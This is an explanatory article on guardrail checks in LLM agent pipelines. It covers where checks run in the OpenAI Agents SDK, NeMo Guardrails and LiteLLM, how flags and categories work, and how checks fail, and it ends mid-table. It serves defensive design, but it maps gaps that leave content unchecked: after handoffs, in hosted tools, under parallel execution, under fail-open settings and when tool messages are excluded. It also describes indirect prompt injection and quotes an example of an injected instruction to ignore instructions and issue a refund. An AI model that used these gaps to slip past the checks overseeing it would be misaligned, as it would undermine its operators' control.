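# Guardrail Checks in LLM Agent Pipelines: Where They Sit, What They Record and How Reliably They Work

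## What a guardrail check does and what routing means

A guardrail check is a software component that compares a large language model's input, output or planned action with a policy, which is a set of rules about what a product permits. The check is separate from the main model and is usually a classifier, often a small language model, though a plain rule such as a list of banned words or a limit on message length also counts. When something appears to break the policy, the check flags it, and the surrounding software determines what happens next. *guardscope* (2026), a study of runtime controls for AI agents, uses the term guardrails for toolkits that run a sequence of checks around each model call, dedicated classifier models, detectors that remove sensitive data, and systems that examine an agent's whole series of actions.

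Guardrail checks grew out of content moderation on websites. Sites first relied on volunteers and user reports, and large platforms later added paid reviewers and automated filters. Moderation APIs, online services that return a verdict on a piece of content, then made such filters available to any developer. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) names OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Perspective API as the early tools for language models. Both were classifiers with a fixed list of categories, and neither suited long conversations. In 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a language model that classified both prompts and responses against a list of risks, and NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit in which developers wrote explicit rules for a conversation, such as that it must not turn to medical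 topics. Many tools have since built on these two, and *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) lists successors to Llama Guard that added languages, resistance to attacks and a middle verdict of "controversial".

### One request through a support system

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps and can call tools, which are functions that look up data or change something in another system. Several agents working together form a pipeline. For example, a company might run its customer support on three agents: a triage agent that reads each new request, a billing agent with tools for finding invoices and issuing refunds, and a technical agent with tools for searching manuals and resetting devices. This design follows a pattern in OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, where a triage agent transfers control of the conversation to a specialist in a step called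 a handoff, and the specialist is then responsible for the reply.

A customer writes that the company charged her twice in March and asks for one payment back. Her request passes six points at which a check could examine something:

1. **The incoming message.** A check can read it before any agent does.
2. **The handoff.** The triage agent selects the billing agent and passes on the conversation. A check can examine both the choice and the text that travels with it.
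3. **The lookup call.** The billing agent asks its invoice tool for the customer's March payments. A check can compare the account number in the call with the customer's own.
4. **The tool's result.** Two invoices come back. An attacker may have planted instructions in a free-text field, a technique known as indirect prompt injection, so a check can read the result before the billing agent does.
5. **The refund call.** This step moves money. A check here is the last one that can prevent a wrong payment.
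6. **The reply.** A check can read the billing agent's answer before the customer sees it.

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), a guardrail framework from Oracle, gives a similar list in more formal terms. It treats a pipeline as a sequence of events, each with a type, sender, receiver, content and context. Its event types include all six points above. They also include the registration of a new tool and a message between agents that transfers no control, neither of which the refund request needs.

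Some pipelines do not expose every point where a check could run. If the company had bought its technical agent from an outside vendor, it might see only the request it sends and the answer it gets back. Kachuee and colleagues call such an agent opaque. The company can still check the request and the answer, but it cannot stop the agent's tool calls because it cannot observe them.

### Score, threshold, flag and action

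A guardrail check gives content a *score* for how strongly it matches a policy category, which is a named area of the policy such as violence or self-harm. If the score is above a set *threshold*, the check returns a *flag*. The *action* is what the software then does about the flag. Flagging a request and blocking it are therefore separate steps, though people often say that a guardrail "blocks" a request to describe the whole process.

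A sample result in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide shows the first three. Given a single frame from a war film, the model returns scores of about 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, marks violence as true and graphic violence as false, and sets an overall flag to true. Nothing has happened to the image at this stage. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, so a news archive might publish the image with a warning and a children's game might reject it.

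Developers can also set their own thresholds. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API* page, which explains how to call the service from NeMo Guardrails, has sample code that stops a conversation if OpenAI's flag is true or, in a separate test, if the violence score exceeds 0.5. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service and warns that policies that rely on the scores, such as this threshold, may then need recalibration.

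Checks do not always flag a prompt by comparing a score with a threshold. GLiGuard, the classifier of Zaratiana and colleagues, assigns every harm category that scores at least 0.5, but if no label reaches that level, it assigns the highest-scoring one. Under the full set of decision rules, any harm label makes the verdict on a prompt unsafe, so a prompt can be flagged on a score below 0.5. Other checks output no score. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber whose classifier emits one token, allow or block. Its operators adjust it mainly by rewriting the lists of permitted and forbidden requests that the classifier receives.

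As for the action, blocking is only the most familiar choice. OpenAI also offers a guardrails library in which a violation stops execution by default, but the developer can switch that off and handle the flag some other way. The support company has at least these options:

- **Block** the message, tool call or reply.
- **Reroute** the request to another agent, another model or a review queue.
- **Ask a person.** In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, an attempt to cancel an order pauses the run until somebody approves or rejects it.
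- **Redact**, for example by removing a card number from a reply and sending the rest.
- **Log only.** Uber first runs a new policy in what Pal and colleagues call shadow mode: it evaluates a sample of live traffic and records its verdicts, while customers notice nothing.

Designs differ on whether the check itself chooses the action. In MAS-Guard, each check returns only a yes or no on whether there is a violation, along with a reason. A separate policy maps violations to one of four responses: allow, send feedback to the agent so that it can correct itself, ask the user to confirm, or block. If several checks lead to different responses to one event, the most restrictive applies. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) argues that agent guards with a binary verdict can only escalate to the user when they cannot settle a case, and it replaces that verdict with a three-way choice between executing, asking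 and refusing. This lets the check treat a doubtful refund differently from a plainly fraudulent one, even when both fall under the same rule. With a separate policy like MAS-Guard's, a company can change its response to a kind of violation without changing the classifier.

### A flag is not a refusal

The main model can also refuse a request itself, even if no check has flagged it. For example, if a customer asks the billing agent for a neighbour's address, the agent may reply that it cannot share other people's data. The rest of the pipeline processes this refusal like any other reply, so a company that counts only flags will miss some of the requests its system refused.

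OpenAI notes that a refusal can trigger a moderation flag if it discusses the harmful subject, so a flagged output may be either a harmful response or an appropriate refusal. Zaratiana and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by making refusal a separate label. Their classifier predicts whether a response complied or refused, and a predicted refusal changes the verdict on the response to safe.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* recommends that one model instance answer the user while another screens the request, because this tends to work better than having a single call do both. The guide gives no figures for this claim.

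### Harmful requests and requests that are merely out of scope

Many checks stop harmless requests that fall outside the agent's purpose. In one of OpenAI's code samples, a customer-support agent has a check for mathematics homework that halts a request to solve 2x + 3 = 11. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes separate classifiers for relevance and safety. The relevance classifier flags a question about the height of the Empire State Building, and the safety classifier flags an attempt to extract the system's hidden instructions.

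Whether a request is in scope depends on the product and, within a pipeline, on the agent. A refund request is in scope for the billing agent but not for the technical agent. What counts as harmful also depends on the product, though less than scope does. Nandwana and colleagues point out that dating content may be acceptable in a service for adults and inappropriate in one for people under 18. Some companies answer out-of-scope requests, or steer the customer back to in-scope topics, instead of rejecting them.

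Requests that are merely out of scope are harder to detect than attacks. Pal and colleagues built a test set of 2,180 labelled messages for four agents, which handled office work, Slack messaging, banking and travel. A classifier given only a general description of each agent caught 92.6% of attacks, such as attempts to export other people's data, but only 57.3% of out-of-scope messages. Given a list of forbidden requests instead, it caught 87.2% of attacks and 14.5% of out-of-scope messages. With a refined list of permitted requests, it caught 97.0% and 93.5%. Permitted requests work better because nobody can list everything an agent is not for. The gain may be overstated, though, because the researchers based the labels on the same lists of permitted requests that they gave the classifier.

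### Agent routing, model routing and policy routing

Anthropic defines routing as classifying an input and directing it to a specialised follow-up step. Its examples include two kinds of routing: sending refund requests and technical questions to different processes, and sending easy questions to a cheaper model.

*Agent routing* is the choice of which agent handles a request. In the support system, the triage agent makes the first choice, and each later handoff is another routing choice. Some pipelines use a manager agent that keeps control of the conversation and calls specialist agents as tools. The choice of specialist then appears as a tool call, so a check on that choice has to run on the tool call.

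*Model routing* means choosing which language model answers a query. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes a layer, separate from the models, that maps each query to one model in a pool, usually to save money on simple questions. The paper distinguishes this from cascading, in which a small model answers first and a larger one takes over if the answer seems inadequate. Checks can also form a cascade, in which a check that uses little compute examines all traffic and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. The choice of model can also depend on safety. In a *fallback*, when a check raises a flag, the system reruns the request on another model, usually a less capable one, whereas a cascade built to save money moves to a more capable one.

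*Policy routing* is the choice of which rules or which specialised check apply. MAS-Guard routes by event. It sends a tool result to a check for planted instructions, and a tool call that would change something to a check on whether the user's request supports it. *AgentGuard* (2026) applies policy routing to coding agents by grouping rules by type of action. An agent about to edit a failing test loads the rule on tests, which permits the edit only if the user explicitly asked for it. This is policy routing without a guardrail check, because the rules are added to the main model's instructions and nothing intercepts the edit if the model disobeys them.

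"Before routing" therefore means something different in each case. A check before agent routing runs on the customer's message before the system has chosen an agent, so it can enforce the company's general rules but not the technical agent's narrower scope. OpenAI's practical guide gives an example in which a message tells the system to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000, and classifiers and fixed rules check the message before any handoff to a refund agent.

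The result of a check that runs before model routing can be used to select the model. Such a check may still come late in the pipeline, because each agent's call to a model can involve a new choice of model. For example, a check just after the handoff to the billing agent runs after agent routing but before model routing. Policy routing partly fixes the order, because a specialised payments check cannot run until something has selected it, so only a general check can run before policy routing.

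### Measuring a check

Suppose the support company runs a check on 1,000 incoming messages and then has people label each one. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Check flags it | Check lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message breaks the policy | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Policy permits the message | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of violating messages that the check flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of permitted messages that it flags, here 19 of 950, or 2%. *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that violate the policy, here 40 of 59, or about 68%. The *flag rate* is the share of all messages that the check flags, here 59 of 1,000, or 5.9%. Even with a false positive rate of 2%, almost a third of the flagged messages in this example are permitted ones, and that proportion grows as violations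 become rarer.

Publications use different names for error rates. Pal and colleagues report a false-blocked rate, which is the false positive rate, and a false-approved rate, which is 100% minus recall.

A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more harmless messages, so a single pair of figures describes a check at only one threshold. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. In September 2024 tests on text, this area ranged from 0.950 for sexual content to 0.637 for threatening harassment, a difference that an overall accuracy figure would not show.

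All these measures except the flag rate depend on what someone has decided to count as a violation. Pal and colleagues tested messages that combined a legitimate request with a forbidden one, as if our customer had asked for her refund and a list of other customers' addresses. Their check blocked 92.2% of these messages. The false positive rate was 3.6% when they labelled the mixed messages as ones to block and 17.1% when they labelled them as ones to allow, although the check's decisions were the same.

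Live traffic is unlabeled, so a check's error rate cannot be calculated from its flags alone. A jump in the flag rate may reflect an attack, a faulty update or a new product that the policy does not yet cover. Uber therefore measures error rates separately from block rates. A stronger model judges stored interactions without seeing the check's verdict. Independent adjudicators then review the cases where the two disagree, and a sample of those where they agree, before these cases are included in any reported figure.

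## Where agent software places its checks

Few agent toolkits offer a ready-made check at all six points in the refund example. Their documentation describes where checks run, which settings apply by default and what happens after a flag, so readers can use it to identify text that goes unchecked. Tests such as guardscope's are needed to show whether a check catches anything. The documentation's sample code can also be wrong. In the JavaScript edition of OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a check meant to stop mathematics homework compares the classifier's answer with the wrong value, so it would let homework through and stop every message classified as something else. A newer OpenAI guide has the correct comparison.

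### The OpenAI Agents SDK

The OpenAI Agents SDK is a library for building agents in Python or JavaScript. Developers attach its checks to an agent or to a tool. The Python documentation, *Guardrails*, gives each kind a fixed position:

- **Input guardrails** run on the user's input, and only for the first agent in the chain.
- **Output guardrails** run on the final output, and only for the agent that produces it.
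- **Tool guardrails** run before or after a function, every time an agent calls it.

An input guardrail receives the same input as the agent. Its code, which may call a separate small model, returns a result with a true-or-false field called a tripwire. If the tripwire is true, the SDK raises an exception and halts the agent. The developer's code must handle the exception, for example by showing the customer a message or rerunning the request on another model. Output guardrails work the same way but check the agent's answer.

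Tool guardrails can let a call proceed, raise an exception, or reject the content. If a guardrail rejects the content, the SDK skips the call or replaces its result with a message, and the run continues so that the agent can correct itself. One sample check rejects any call whose arguments contain the first characters of a secret key, with an instruction to remove secrets before calling the tool.

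OpenAI attaches input guardrails to individual agents because different agents tend to need different ones. But only the first agent's input guardrails run, so a billing agent's input check won't run on a request that came in through a triage agent.

Tool guardrails cover only functions that the developer has written and registered as tools. They do not apply to handoffs, because those go through separate code in the SDK. They also do not apply to tools that OpenAI hosts, such as web search, file search and the code interpreter, or to the built-in tools that control a computer, run shell commands and edit files. A shell command can do more damage than most functions a support company would write. For these cases OpenAI points developers to human approval, and its guide lists shell commands among the actions that should pause a run.

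### The refund request after the handoff

Suppose the support company gives each of its three agents an input guardrail and an output guardrail. It also puts a tool guardrail on the refund function. The customer's request then meets these checks:

| Point in the request | Does a check run? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming message | Yes | The triage agent comes first, so its input guardrail runs |
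| Handoff | No | Tool guardrails do not cover handoffs, and the billing agent is not first |
| Lookup call | No | The lookup function has no tool guardrail |
| Lookup result | No | The lookup function has no tool guardrail |
| Refund call | Yes | The refund function has a tool guardrail |
| Reply | Yes | The billing agent gives the final answer, so its output guardrail runs |

The customer's words passed the triage agent's check but went through no other. If the company attached a narrower billing rule to the billing agent's input, that rule had no effect. The billing agent also received, unchecked, whatever the triage agent added to the conversation and the two invoices, including the free-text field where an attacker could have planted instructions.

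The check on the refund call might stop a payment that such instructions caused, but it would not stop the agent from following instructions to look up another customer's invoices and include them in the reply. Only the billing agent's output guardrail could prevent that disclosure, and it would have to recognise that the invoices belong to somebody else.

The company can close part of this gap by also running tool guardrails before and after each call to the lookup function. OpenAI recommends placing validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, and warns against relying only on agent-level guardrails in workflows where a manager agent calls specialists. The gap remains at the handoff. It also remains where a manager calls another agent as a tool, because the SDK does not directly expose tool-guardrail options for agents that developers turn into tools. Human approval covers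 more cases, because a tool that needs approval pauses the run even after a handoff or inside a nested agent.

A second message from the same customer can go through different checks. If the company's software starts the new run with the billing agent, which is already handling the conversation, the billing agent's input guardrail runs and the triage agent's does not. Any general rule attached only to the triage agent no longer applies, so general rules belong on every agent that can start a run.

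Other products avoid this dependence on agent order. Cloudera's *Guardrails in Agent Studio* describes checks that a developer defines once for the whole workflow. They can run before a message goes to the model, after the model responds, before a tool runs, and after the tool returns data but before the model processes it. A rule that concerns only the technical agent fits this design less naturally, because each check applies to the whole workflow.

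### Blocking and parallel checks

A blocking check must finish before the next step starts, while a parallel check runs at the same time as that step. In the Agents SDK, input guardrails run in parallel by default.

In this invented example, the input check takes 2 seconds and the agents take 3 seconds to produce a reply. The customer waits 5 seconds if the check blocks the agents from starting until it finishes, or 3 seconds if it runs in parallel with them. In the parallel case, the triage agent hands over to the billing agent at 0.6 seconds, the billing agent looks up the invoices at 1.2 and the refund function runs at 1.8. The check flags the message at 2 seconds and the SDK cancels the run, but the refund has already gone through.

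*Guardrails* warns that with parallel execution, the agent may have spent tokens and executed tools before the SDK cancels it. OpenAI advises blocking execution when starting the agent is too costly or risky, and parallel execution when speed matters more than wasted work. A company that keeps the parallel default has accepted that risk, perhaps without noticing. It can protect refunds without slowing down every request by putting a tool guardrail on the refund function. The guardrail runs before the function does, so only requests that reach the refund step have to wait for it. Output guardrails always start after the agent has finished, so they add their full duration to the wait and cannot prevent any tool call.

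Parallel execution carries less risk in NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* describes an option called speculative generation, which starts the input checks and the main model's response at the same time. If the checks finish first and flag the request, NeMo cancels the model call. If the model finishes first, NeMo holds the response until the checks finish and discards it if they flag the request. The engine that offers this option doesn't execute tools itself but passes the model's tool calls to the application to run. A discarded response therefore wastes tokens, but any tool call in it never reaches the application.

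In NVIDIA's example, 2% of a service's requests are unsafe. The other 98% no longer wait separately for the input check, but the operator pays to generate responses to the unsafe 2% and then discards them. The example leaves out harmless requests that the check flags by mistake. At a false positive rate of 2%, these would raise the share of discarded responses from 2% to about 4%.

A parallel check is also poorly suited to redaction, because a check that removes a card number from a message has to finish before the model reads the message. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, NeMo turns speculative generation off when an input check rewrites content, and runs the checks one after another so that each receives the rewritten text.

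### The rails of NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA calls its checks rails and sorts them by the point at which they run. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five and notes that input and output rails are the most common:

- **Input rails** run on the user's message before the model receives it. They can look for harmful content, attempts to bypass the model's rules and forbidden topics, or mask personal data.
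- **Dialog rails** run once the software has worked out what the user wants, and steer the conversation from there. The support company could use one to make the customer confirm an amount before a refund.
- **Retrieval rails** run on passages that a document search has returned.
- **Execution rails** run before and after a custom action, such as a function that looks up an invoice.
- **Output rails** run on the model's response before the user gets it.

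Unlike the guardrail checks described so far, dialog rails direct the conversation as well as examine it. None of the five is tied to a handoff between agents.

Which rails can run in NeMo depends on which of its two engines is in use. LLMRails supports all five types. IORails is built for speed and supports input rails, output rails and a separate set of tool rails, but not dialog, retrieval or execution rails. NVIDIA counts 78 places where its built-in rails can run, and IORails handles 59 of them. The recommended entry point uses IORails if that engine can run the whole configuration and LLMRails otherwise. Only IORails supports speculative generation, so a company that adds a retrieval rail to protect its document search loses the faster input check.

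The tool rails on IORails check the structure of tool calls and results. According to NVIDIA's *Tool Calling*, one rail confirms that the model has called a declared tool with arguments that match the tool's declared format. In the support system, this rail would block a call to a nonexistent tool or a refund call without an invoice number. It would allow a refund on somebody else's invoice if the invoice number was in the right format. A second rail confirms that each tool result answers an earlier call and names the right tool. It does not check the result for harmful content, so it would let through instructions planted in an invoice.

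If a developer misspells the name of a tool rail in the configuration, NeMo falls back to LLMRails and runs none of the IORails tool rails. NeMo only logs a warning when this happens, unless the developer has used a setting that makes the fallback an error.

Output rails have gaps too. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the rails check only the answer. On IORails, a response that contains only tool calls skips the text output rails. Output rails would have to make no mistakes to justify NVIDIA's claim that with speculative generation "no unsafe responses will be seen" because the rails check every response. The documentation reports no error rates for them.

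### Checks at a gateway

A gateway is a server that sits between an organisation's applications and the models they call. LiteLLM is one such product. Its checks attach to model calls, and LiteLLM's *Guardrails* defines four modes for them:

| Mode | When the check runs | Can it block? | Can it rewrite text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| pre_call | Before the model call | Yes | Yes |
| during_call | Alongside the model call | Yes | Not reliably |
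| post_call | After the model responds | Yes, with an exception for streamed responses | Yes |
| logging_only | In the background, after the call has finished | No | No |

In during_call mode, LiteLLM withholds the response until the check finishes, much as NeMo does with speculative generation. Fiddler, a company whose checks plug into LiteLLM, recommends this mode to customers who want lower latency and do not need redaction.

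A gateway check can cover much of what the Agents SDK leaves unchecked after a handoff. When the billing agent takes over, it has to send the conversation to a model. When the lookup returns two invoices, they go to the model in another call. An operator can set a pre_call check to run on every request, so it checks both the conversation and the invoices, no matter which agent came first.

Two LiteLLM settings can reopen the gap. One excludes system messages, which contain the developer's instructions, from checks, and the other excludes tool messages, which contain the results of tool calls. Operators may want to exclude system messages because some applications send a long system prompt with every request, and a strict filter for prompt attacks may block the request even if the user wrote something harmless. If an operator also excludes tool messages, any check that honours the setting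 will not scan the invoices for planted instructions.

The gateway can also intercept the refund call, because the model's response contains the proposed call before the support company's software executes it. A post_call check can block the call or change its arguments, but it cannot observe the refund function itself. If ordinary program code issues a refund without calling a model, that refund bypasses the gateway.

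Streaming complicates output checks because the customer starts reading before the response is complete. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* warns that a developer's own post_call check may run on a streamed response only after the customer has received all of it, when the check can write to the log but not block the response. Some built-in checks instead hold back the whole stream by default until the response has passed. Because checks in the same mode can differ in this way, an operator has to test how each one behaves. NeMo's output rails also hold back the complete response by default. NVIDIA acknowledges that this adds latency, especially for long responses, and offers a streaming mode that sends text in increments.

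### What information a check has at each position

A check on the incoming message has the customer's words and perhaps her account details, but no destination or tool call to examine. A blocking check at this point can stop a request with almost no processing and prevent every later step. In OpenAI's worked example of an assistant for a private equity firm, each query goes through two sets of checks, then a triage agent and its specialists, and finally the output checks.

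After agent routing, a check can also use the chosen agent's scope, tools and permissions, though how much of this it receives depends on the software. LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API* lists what the gateway sends to an outside check: the text and images, the definitions of the tools on offer, any tool calls, and the key, user and team behind the request. The list has no field for the agent's name, but the support company could tell its agents apart by giving each one its own key. When the gateway later sends the model's response for checking, it leaves out the tool definitions, so a check on the refund call receives the call's arguments but not the list of other tools the agent could have used.

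Custom checks inside LiteLLM can also read which model the gateway has selected, so they can apply rules that depend on the routing decision. For example, a company with one model on its own servers and another at an outside provider can check for personal data only in requests going to the provider.

A check on a tool call has the most specific information, because the action is fixed by then. OpenAI gives the example of authorised cybersecurity work, in which a client has agreed to let an agent test certain systems during a certain period. The check compares the target, action, arguments, caller's identity and time with what the client approved. A check on the user's first message could not make this comparison, because that message may not have named a target. OpenAI advises giving the reviewer the exact action and only as much context as it needs.

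TrueFoundry, which sells another gateway, lets operators attach a rule to a tool or model so that the rule covers every agent that calls that tool or model. The support company could protect its refund function this way, however a request reaches it. TrueFoundry also warns that blocking one step can make a whole chain of agent steps fail, so a false positive does more harm than it would in a simple chat. It recommends running new checks in audit mode first.

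### Retrieved documents

Agents often search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The support company's technical agent does this with its manuals. The passages arrive after any check on the customer's message has run, and someone other than the customer or the company may have written them.

Whether the Agents SDK can check these passages depends on how the company built the search. If the technical agent searches with a function the company wrote, a tool guardrail can read the passages and replace them with a rejection message. If it uses OpenAI's hosted file search, tool guardrails do not run, although the two versions would look the same to a customer.

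NeMo has retrieval rails, which NVIDIA says ensure that only trusted content reaches the model. NVIDIA's table of use cases is narrower. It lists retrieval rails for personal data and for document search in general, but lists jailbreak protection only under input rails. The sample configuration checks retrieved passages for sensitive data. A company worried about instructions planted in those passages would probably have to add its own rail.

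Other products leave the timing to the developer. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a service that checks a text without generating a response, and suggests sending it retrieved passages and tool data. The check runs only where the developer calls it. OpenAI's separate guardrails library instead runs its prompt injection detector before and after each tool call. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the detector tests whether the tool's actions align with what the user asked for. If a search for a reset procedure led to a refund call, the call would be suspicious under that test, however the planted text was worded.

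### When a check fails to run

A check is a program, often on another server, and it may time out or return an error instead of a verdict. The surrounding software fails open if it then lets the request continue, and fails closed if it stops the request.

Products differ in what they do by default when a check fails to run, and OpenAI's own guidance varies. In OpenAI's guardrails library, a check that cannot run counts as not triggered by default, and the request goes ahead. OpenAI's example is an invalid model name, so a typo in the configuration could disable a check while its tripwire reads false, as it would after a clean pass. Developers can switch to a strict mode that raises an exception instead. For cybersecurity agents, however, OpenAI advises that the software fail closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable.

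By default, LiteLLM blocks a request if the outside service that should check it fails. Operators can instead choose a setting that lets requests through only if the service is unreachable, or one that lets them through after any error, including a garbled answer. LiteLLM warns that the second setting bypasses the check completely whenever the check fails. Under both settings, a valid verdict to block still blocks the request. LiteLLM logs these bypasses at its critical level, so operators can count the unchecked requests.

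A retry can succeed after a slow check times out, but the customer has to wait for it. Each retry gets the full timeout, so a check with a 5-second timeout can take 10 seconds with one retry, or 30 seconds with the maximum of five, before LiteLLM stops trying. LiteLLM does not retry a refused connection or a server error.

NVIDIA's NeMo tool rails also fail closed, but the reply depends on why the request was stopped. After a violation, the default reply is that the system cannot respond to the request. If a rail cannot complete its check because its provider is unavailable, the reply mentions an internal error. The application can then retry after an outage without retrying requests that were blocked for a violation. Without this distinction, an outage at the checking service would look like a rise in violations.

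If every check failed closed, an outage in the homework filter would shut out customers with real billing problems. An attacker could get a payment through by overloading the refund check if it failed open. The company could reasonably let messages through when the homework filter is down and hold refunds until the refund check works again or a person approves them.

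## Policy categories and the record of why a request was stopped

If a check returns only a flag, the support company knows that the check stopped a message but not which rule it applied. Many checks therefore attach a policy category to the flag. The category can determine what the software does next, and it may be the only explanation the customer or a later reviewer gets.

### How a category system is built

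A category system starts with a list of what the operator wants to catch. The game platform Roblox uses 25 categories. Nandwana and colleagues list familiar ones, such as child exploitation and terrorism, and others that matter mainly on a platform like Roblox, such as paid random items and directing users to other sites.

A long list of policy categories is hard to test. Roblox's public test set has 2,872 examples, of which 1,980 break no rule. The category for illegal and regulated goods has 124 examples, but three of the 25 categories have none, and intellectual property has only one, which is too few to estimate recall.

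Each category also needs a definition that states what it includes and excludes. One section of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits creating malware and breaking into computer systems without the owner's permission, but exempts security research on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test. The exemption depends on ownership or permission, which the request may not mention. A classifier that receives only the words "find a way into this server" cannot tell who owns the server.

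The designer must then choose between one label per request and several. Suppose a message asks the billing agent for another customer's card number so that the sender can go shopping with it. This is both a privacy violation and fraud. GLiGuard, the classifier of Zaratiana and colleagues, computes a raw score *s* for each label and converts it into a probability in one of two ways:

- For tasks with a single correct answer, such as safe or unsafe, it uses a softmax. This divides e^*s* for each label by the sum of e^*s* over all labels, so the probabilities add up to 1.
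- For its 14 types of harm, it uses a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−*s*), on each label separately.

If privacy and fraud both have a raw score of 2 and a third label has −2, a softmax gives privacy and fraud just under 0.5 each, so neither reaches GLiGuard's threshold of 0.5. The sigmoid gives each about 0.88, so both labels apply.

Zaratiana and colleagues intend these labels for routing and audit logs. However, their main benchmarks test whether GLiGuard detects harm, not whether it picks the right type, and GPT-4.1 generated the harm-type labels in the training data. An operator who routes requests by harm type relies on a less tested part of the classifier.

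Severity belongs on a separate scale, because one category can cover both mild and extreme cases. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI has a severity threshold for each risk category, which customers can change. A news archive could therefore permit fairly graphic violence and keep a strict limit on self-harm. A request above the threshold fails with an error that identifies the category. Qwen3Guard, another classifier, has a "controversial" verdict for content that some policies permit and others prohibit, regardless of its severity.

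### Fixed taxonomies and policies supplied at run time

A fixed taxonomy is a list of categories that a classifier learns in training. Meta's Llama Guard is the best-known classifier that uses one. Its third version has 14 categories. Thirteen are hazards, such as violent crimes, defamation and privacy, from a list by MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The other covers abuse of code interpreters. When Llama Guard labels content unsafe, it also outputs the codes of the categories involved. Two companies that use the same version can compare their privacy flags, because the category has the same definition at both.

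The support company also has rules that are not on any such list. For example, only the account holder may request a refund. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) point out in *LPG* that rules for agents often apply to a particular tool, task or customer, and change faster than anyone can retrain a classifier.

The alternative is to give the classifier the policy as text along with each request. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models from 2025, works this way. A developer writes the policy, and the model reasons about whether the content breaks it before giving a verdict. The developer can change a rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

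Nandwana and colleagues trained their model, Roblox Guard 1.0, to apply category lists absent from its training data. They started from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and used more than 384,000 examples, some from publicly available safety datasets and some synthetic. To make the synthetic examples, they gave a language model Roblox's policy document and had it write prompts designed to provoke violations. Three other models answered the prompts, and further models judged whether the answers broke the policy.

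The public datasets had different category lists. The researchers kept each dataset's labels instead of merging them, and treated every category as a separate task. Training on several definitions of similar harms should make the model rely more on the definition it is given. The researchers also used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to write a rationale for each label based on the dataset's own definitions. During training, they varied the order of the rationale, verdict and category so that the model would not depend on a single output format.

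LPG, or Latent Policy Guardrail, links each verdict to specific rules. Its input is a piece of content *x* and a policy *P* with *K* numbered items. Its output is a verdict *y*, which is safe or unsafe, and the set *P\** of items that the content violates:

*P\** ⊆ {1, …, *K*}, with *P\** = ∅ when *y* = safe

Suppose the support company's policy has three items:

1. Only the account holder may request a refund.
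2. Refunds above $500 need a manager's approval.
3. Agents must not disclose one customer's data to another.

A customer's request for a copy of her neighbour's invoice and a $40 refund on it violates items 1 and 3, so the correct output is "unsafe, policy 1, 3". For the customer who paid twice in March, the correct output is "safe" and the set of violated items is empty. The company has to store the exact list that the classifier received with each verdict, because the item numbers can change. If somebody later inserts a new rule at the top, the old item 3 becomes item 4.

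LPG analyses what the user is trying to do, selects the policy items that might apply, and then gives a verdict. Writing out the first two stages would be slow, so LPG carries them out in ten internal states, four for intent and six for policy, and converts only the verdict into text. Li and colleagues trained these states to match those of a teacher model that does write out its reasoning. In training, LPG also had to reconstruct a short summary of each stage from its states, which encouraged them to retain the relevant content. In the researchers' tests, a check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 8.4 seconds for a model of similar size that reasons in text. Because LPG's reasoning is not written out, an auditor can see which policy item applied but not why.

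A classifier does not always apply the policy it receives. Li and colleagues took unsafe examples and deleted only the rules that each one broke, so the correct verdict became safe. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose language model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and a version that reasons first did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, a classifier built specifically for run-time policies, did so in only 36%. If a company removes a rule from its policy, such a classifier may therefore continue to enforce it. Changing the order of the rules, which should have made no difference, also cut DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

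On a test set with shuffled and deleted rules, LPG was 72.2% accurate, slightly ahead of DynaGuard-8B at 71.8%. These scores measure only whether the verdict of safe or unsafe was correct, not how often LPG cites the right rule.

### Anthropic's refusal object

Several of Anthropic's Claude models have safety classifiers that can stop a request, in which case the API returns an object that gives the reason. Anthropic calls this a refusal, although a classifier made the decision and not the main model. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal by Claude itself looks like any other text response and a request that fails input validation gets an error code, both without the object.

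Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives a sample response to a request that a classifier stopped before Claude had written anything. These are its main fields:

- **stop_reason** has the value "refusal", which shows that a classifier intervened.
- **content** is empty. If the classifier intervenes midway through an answer, this field can contain partial text, which developers should discard.
- **category** contains the policy area, here "cyber".
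- **explanation** contains a sentence for people to read: "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." The wording can change, so software should display it and not search it for keywords.
- **usage** contains token counts, here 412 for the input and 0 for the output.

The category and explanation are in a field called stop_details. If the developer has asked for automatic fallback, that field can also include the name of a model to retry with.

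A refusal arrives with HTTP status 200, the code for success, so a monitoring system that counts errors would miss it. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, a refused turn can have the ordinary stop reason "end_turn", and its stop_details can be null. Developers there have to check both fields for a refusal.

The category field has five named values, and it can also be null:

| Category | What triggers it | Billed if stopped before any output? |
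|---|---|---|
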